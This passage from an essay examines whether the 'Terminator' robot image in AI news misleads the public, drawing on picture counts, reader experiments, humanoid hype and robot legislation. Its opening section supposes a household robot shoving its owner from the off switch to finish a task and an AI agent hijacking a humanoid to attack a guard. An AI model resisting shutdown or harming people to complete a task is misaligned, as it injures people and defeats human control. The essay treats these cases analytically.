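None of this would mean that robots were harming people out of hostility. But if household robots ran on models that can plan for hours, a robot could harm somebody because the harm helps it finish a task, which has not been a cause of the accidents so far.

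### What would count as the image coming true

For an incident to match the robot image, it would have to meet roughly these conditions:

- A humanlike robot seriously hurt someone by physical force.
- Nobody was steering the robot, had ordered the harm or had broken into the software.
- The software was pursuing a goal, and hurting or overpowering the person was a step towards it.

The kick in Xinjiang at most partly meets the first condition, since the boy was not badly hurt, and it fails the third. The drones fail the first condition, and most of them also fail the second. The conditions do not require a plan to wipe out humanity, or hatred, since Skynet has none. A household robot would meet the conditions if it shoved its owner away from the off switch so it could finish the washing-up, and broke the owner's wrist.

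A harder case to classify would be an AI agent that breaks into somebody else's humanoid and uses it to attack a guard. Strictly, this fails the second condition, because the robot's own software wouldn't be at fault. It would still be closer to the plot of *The Terminator* than the washing-up robot is, because Skynet is also a network that uses robots to carry out its attacks. People who see the film as a story about a computer would say it had come true, though others who see it as a story about a metal skeleton might disagree because the robot itself didn't decide to attack.

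In September 2026 a humanoid built by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that the robot was supposed to mimic human movements and seems to have malfunctioned. The kick looks like what AI researchers have warned about, a machine preventing people from switching it off, but a malfunction is much more likely to explain one kick by a machine built to copy people. Video alone could not show which explanation was right.

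To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know whether the software had recognised the remote control and what it was trying to do. A planner like Google's writes out its steps as text, which investigators could read, although it might be incomplete or misleading. A model that only turns sensor readings into movements leaves no written plan, so investigators might have little more than the video and a list of joint positions.

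## What robot pictures lead people to believe about AI

The robot image can mislead the public only if editors use it and readers believe it. Critics tend to assume both. The few researchers who have checked have so far found that newspapers use the image less, and readers believe it less, than critics assume.

### How often robots appear in the news

The most careful count comes from Germany, where *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) recorded the objects in 818 pictures from 589 articles in six national newspapers and magazines. The articles had AI in the headline or subtitle and came from 2019 or the year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In both periods people made up about 45% of the objects, and they were usually the people the article was about. Robots fell from 16% to 7% of the objects, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

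These percentages understate the share of pictures with a robot, because one picture can contain several objects. The 67 robots of the later period appeared in at most 10% of its 668 pictures, compared with at most about 23% in 2019. The number of robots still rose, from about 35 to 67, because the papers printed more than four times as many AI pictures in the later period.

Nearly all the later robots (97%) looked human, although the count does not separate menacing robots from friendly ones. Only 8% of articles about generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, included a picture of a robot. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the pictures and text did not differ strikingly.

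That conclusion is a little generous. It depends on treating a robot as largely suitable for an article on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, because engineers often use the method in robotics. But they also use it to train chatbots and game-playing programs. Critics complain about robots being used as a symbol for AI in general, and the papers often used them that way too, though less often in the later period.

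Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, got a different result from pictures on AItopics, a website that collects news about AI. Robots were the most common type of image in their sample and became more common between 2015 and 2019, according to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues. Both findings can be true. Zhai and colleagues studied online news from before ChatGPT, when fewer readers had used a chatbot and editors had no familiar chatbot screen to show. They also used software to sort the pictures into ten groups by visual similarity, whereas the German team listed objects by hand. Portraits of scientists and managers can look very different from one another, so software might split them among several groups and leave robots as the largest.

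Critics may also overestimate the problem because of where they look. Better Images of AI invites people to type "AI images" into a search engine, which shows the pictures available rather than the ones newspapers print. In 2022, *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, a post on the blog AI Snake Oil, reported that 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" on the stock-photo site Shutterstock contained humanoids or robots. It also reported humanoids in more than 90% of 80 pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from four prompts about AI. The post warned of a feedback loop in which news sites publish such pictures and developers then train new generators on them.

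A count of pictures also gives a small photo on page 12 the same weight as a cover. In early 2026, the cover of Der Spiegel, one of the six German titles, showed a head that was half human and half metal skull, with one glowing red eye. An image generator made it, according to *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), an essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Many people who never opened the magazine will have seen that cover at a newsagent's.

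### What the pictures do to readers

Direct evidence about the effect of robot pictures is thin. The closest test is Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, who ran an experiment with 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could end humanity, and some read both. Participants then saw one of the following, chosen at random:

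- no picture
- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two real, friendly-looking personal robots
- a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film

Afterwards, the participants gave their views on developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers averaged into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Each group had at least 450 people, so a difference of a fifth of a point would probably have shown up. The words had a small effect: support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one. Pictures mattered slightly in combination with words. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the speaker and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film robots with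 the frightening one.

A picture of the Terminator may therefore do very little above a neutral story but may reinforce a story about extinction. However, this result comes from one brief viewing, and people see such pictures for years. Bingaman and colleagues also measured support for AI rather than beliefs about it. A participant could have come to believe that advanced AI is a metal skeleton and still have wanted the government to fund it. Not measuring beliefs is a serious gap, because the main complaint about the robot image is that it gives people false ones.

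Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured some beliefs, but they varied words instead of pictures. Their 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read texts that differed in a similar way about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products.

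Humanlike wording made little or no difference to whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, whom they blamed for harm, or how well they thought safety tests worked. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data, so they could find evidence for "little or no effect" rather than merely fail to find an effect. A separate group who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI changed their views substantially and began to describe AI in more humanlike terms. This suggests that people talk about AI as if it were a person partly because they fear it.

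In the only experiment that comes close to testing whether pictures of AI influence people more than wording does, the words mattered more. This differs from research cited by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, which found that people remember images easily and that when a picture and a text conflict, the picture often has more influence.

People also seem able to tell different kinds of AI apart. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 Americans pictures and short descriptions of AI systems, animals, objects and people. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They held a Tesla with self-driving software more morally responsible for harm than any of the other 13 AI systems, and about as responsible as a chimpanzee. This means people can blame a machine that has no face. The researchers did not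 show the same AI with and without a humanlike body, so their results cannot isolate the effect of having one.

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, were consistently more worried about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction, according to a summary by Hoes quoted in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Software can cause all three without a robot, although robots could take some of the jobs. The ranking does not show how people imagine extinction happening. It would be more useful to ask whether they expect a dangerous AI to attack with machines or through computer networks, but published surveys do not seem to ask this.

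The strongest evidence of confusion is an older British survey, cited by AI Snake Oil, in which 25% of people defined AI as robots. AI Snake Oil has "no doubt" that pictures are partly to blame. That may be right, but films, toys and the word "robot" itself could have had the same effect. Most of those people have probably used a chatbot since then, which may have corrected the mistake more effectively than better stock photos would.

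### Overrating the robots that exist

Real humanoids can mislead people in a different way. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist who co-founded the robot maker Agility Robotics, compares a dancing robot arm with a dancing humanoid. People who watch the arm may just think it looks cool, but if a humanoid does the same dance, they assume it can do everything else a human dancer can, such as climb stairs or carry a tray through a crowd. Hurst adds that many startups "kind of prey on that" to raise money. Agility competes with some of those startups, but it also sells humanoids, which makes the remark awkward for the company.

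Some companies encourage the mistake through their claims. Deccan Herald's profile of Rodney Brooks, *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, reports that entrepreneurs now promise humanlike robots that can do anything a person can. But Figure's robots, which are among the better ones, had a 56% completion rate on three familiar chores in unfamiliar homes.

Evidence for Hurst's claim is mostly indirect. Ladak and colleagues describe earlier research in which people rated eight real AI systems on their ability to plan and feel, and gave the highest ratings to two humanlike robots, Sophia and Boston Dynamics' Atlas. A human shape therefore seems to raise people's estimate of a machine's mind. But participants still rated every system as less able to plan and act than a frog, which gives little reason to think they took Atlas for a person. In Nakajima's experiment, people could barely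 tell whether someone was steering a robot. This shows that viewers are often wrong about whether a robot is being controlled, but not that they always overrate it.

Hurst's example would make a good experiment. Researchers could film a robot arm and a humanoid performing the same movement, show each video to different people, and ask what else the machine could do. They could then test the machines to see how accurate each group's guesses were. Without a study like this, nobody can say how large the error is, or whether it shrinks after people spend an afternoon with a slow humanoid.

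Few people have had the chance to see a humanoid robot in person. Scientific American describes watching robots dance and kickbox online, then looking up to find no androids on the pavement. As long as people see humanoids mainly on video, the maker can choose the best take.

The mistake also harms different people. A picture of a robot above a story about chatbots may lead a reader to take the wrong precautions against fraud. Overrating a humanoid may cost investors and buyers money, and could get somebody hurt. A human dancer would usually notice a child coming close and stop, but the G1 that kicked a boy in Xinjiang did not. A spectator who assumes a robot is as aware as a dancer has little reason to keep away.

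Makers are now trying to make their robots look less like those in films, which could add to this problem. Key (2026), a technology journalist, finds Tesla's Optimus and Boston Dynamics' Atlas "freakish" and thinks many households will too. Key cites friendlier designs such as Sprout, from Amazon's Fauna Robotics, which is 107 centimetres tall with jaunty eyebrows, and Sunday Robotics' Memo, which moves on wheels and wears a baseball cap. Being small does make a robot safer, but the eyebrows and cap only make it look safer, as did the clown wig on the G1 in Xinjiang.

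The two mistakes need different corrections. An editor can remove the robot picture from a story about a chatbot, but a video of a real humanoid mainly needs a caption that gives the number of attempts and indicates whether a person was controlling the robot.

### Whether robots distract from software

Critics also say the robot image takes attention that other dangers deserve. In an essay on a Der Spiegel cover story that called AI a potential "killing machine", HIIG argues that the phrase hides ordinary systems that already affect people's lives, such as programs that help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and which posts stay online. HIIG also objects that the magazine never used the term "autonomous weapons systems", which governments have used in discussing rules at the United Nations since 2014. In December 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on such weapons.

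The objection about weapons is fair, since readers who do not know the term will struggle to follow the talks. But by HIIG's own account, the cover story also described how people had used the language model Claude for cyberattacks. The metal skull was therefore illustrating an article partly about software, and it may be why some readers read about hacking at all.

Hoes and Gilardi tested a similar claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about AI remained just as concerned about its present harms, according to the University of Zurich, where the researchers work. This is good evidence that fear of one AI danger does not simply replace fear of another. However, the warnings were in words, not pictures, and people answering a survey can express concern about several dangers at once, while in a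 newsroom or a parliament one story or bill can take the place of another.

Lawmakers are therefore a useful second test, and American lawmakers have noticed humanoids. In November 2025 two senators introduced the *ROBOT Act of 2025*, about national security risks from humanoids made in certain countries. In March 2026 Tom Cotton, a senior Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, followed with the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, which would stop the government buying or operating Chinese humanoids, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* (2026). The *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (GUARD Act) would put some humanoid and four-legged robots on a federal list of restricted communications equipment. In July the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban the armed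 forces from using Chinese robots, according to Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026).

These bills largely reflect a fear of the robots' software and have little to do with the Terminator. Supporters of the GUARD Act fear that China could use connected robots for espionage and sabotage, and they compare the robots to Chinese drones and telephone equipment, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). The flaws that researchers found in Unitree's robots make this fear reasonable.

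Rules elsewhere address other dangers. San Mateo County in California voted in August 2026 to require permits and an emergency kill switch for commercial humanoids, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The kill switch is perhaps the closest of these measures to the films, although factory machines have had stop buttons for decades. China's industry ministry has proposed limits on "excessive emotional companionship" from humanoids because it is concerned that people will like them too much, according to The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026). The draft also calls for tamper-proof identities and a one-click switch for a robot's emotional functions, according to Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*.

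There is little sign that any of this has displaced work on software. When the House received a bill for a national robotics commission, the trade publication The Robot Report wrote that robotics had "not been a top legislative priority" in Washington, though it thought this could be changing. The committee that heard evidence on the GUARD Act took up bills on AI, broadband and illegal robocalls in the same session. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (August 2026) includes bills against fraudulent advertisements and AI impersonation. The list cannot show which bills politicians would have written if humanoids had never gone on sale, but its contents suggest that Congress does not equate AI with robots.

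If anything, rules for the physical dangers of humanoid robots, such as falling on someone, are late, despite decades of films about killer robots. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies only from January 20, 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a guide for manufacturers looked at five international safety standards for humanoid and other legged robots, none of which had been published yet.

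Defenders of the robot image can reply that a vivid picture draws attention to real risks that would otherwise seem too abstract. Aryeh Englander found that the comparison with *The Terminator* did make AI risk feel more real to some listeners. But that attention may not last or lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find nothing in the story that relates to their own lives. Drawing on earlier evidence and a test of messages on 1,063 people, they report that concern rises more when the harm is personal, such as losing a job, a relationship or one's mental health.

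Several of the authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. They tested messages rather than pictures, but their results still suggest that a metal skull is a poor choice for anyone who wants readers to do something about AI. A picture of a humanoid loading shelves at a reader's own workplace might do better, because it would connect a real machine to a worry the reader already has. But it would show a different danger, and would not warn the reader about an AI that breaks into computers.
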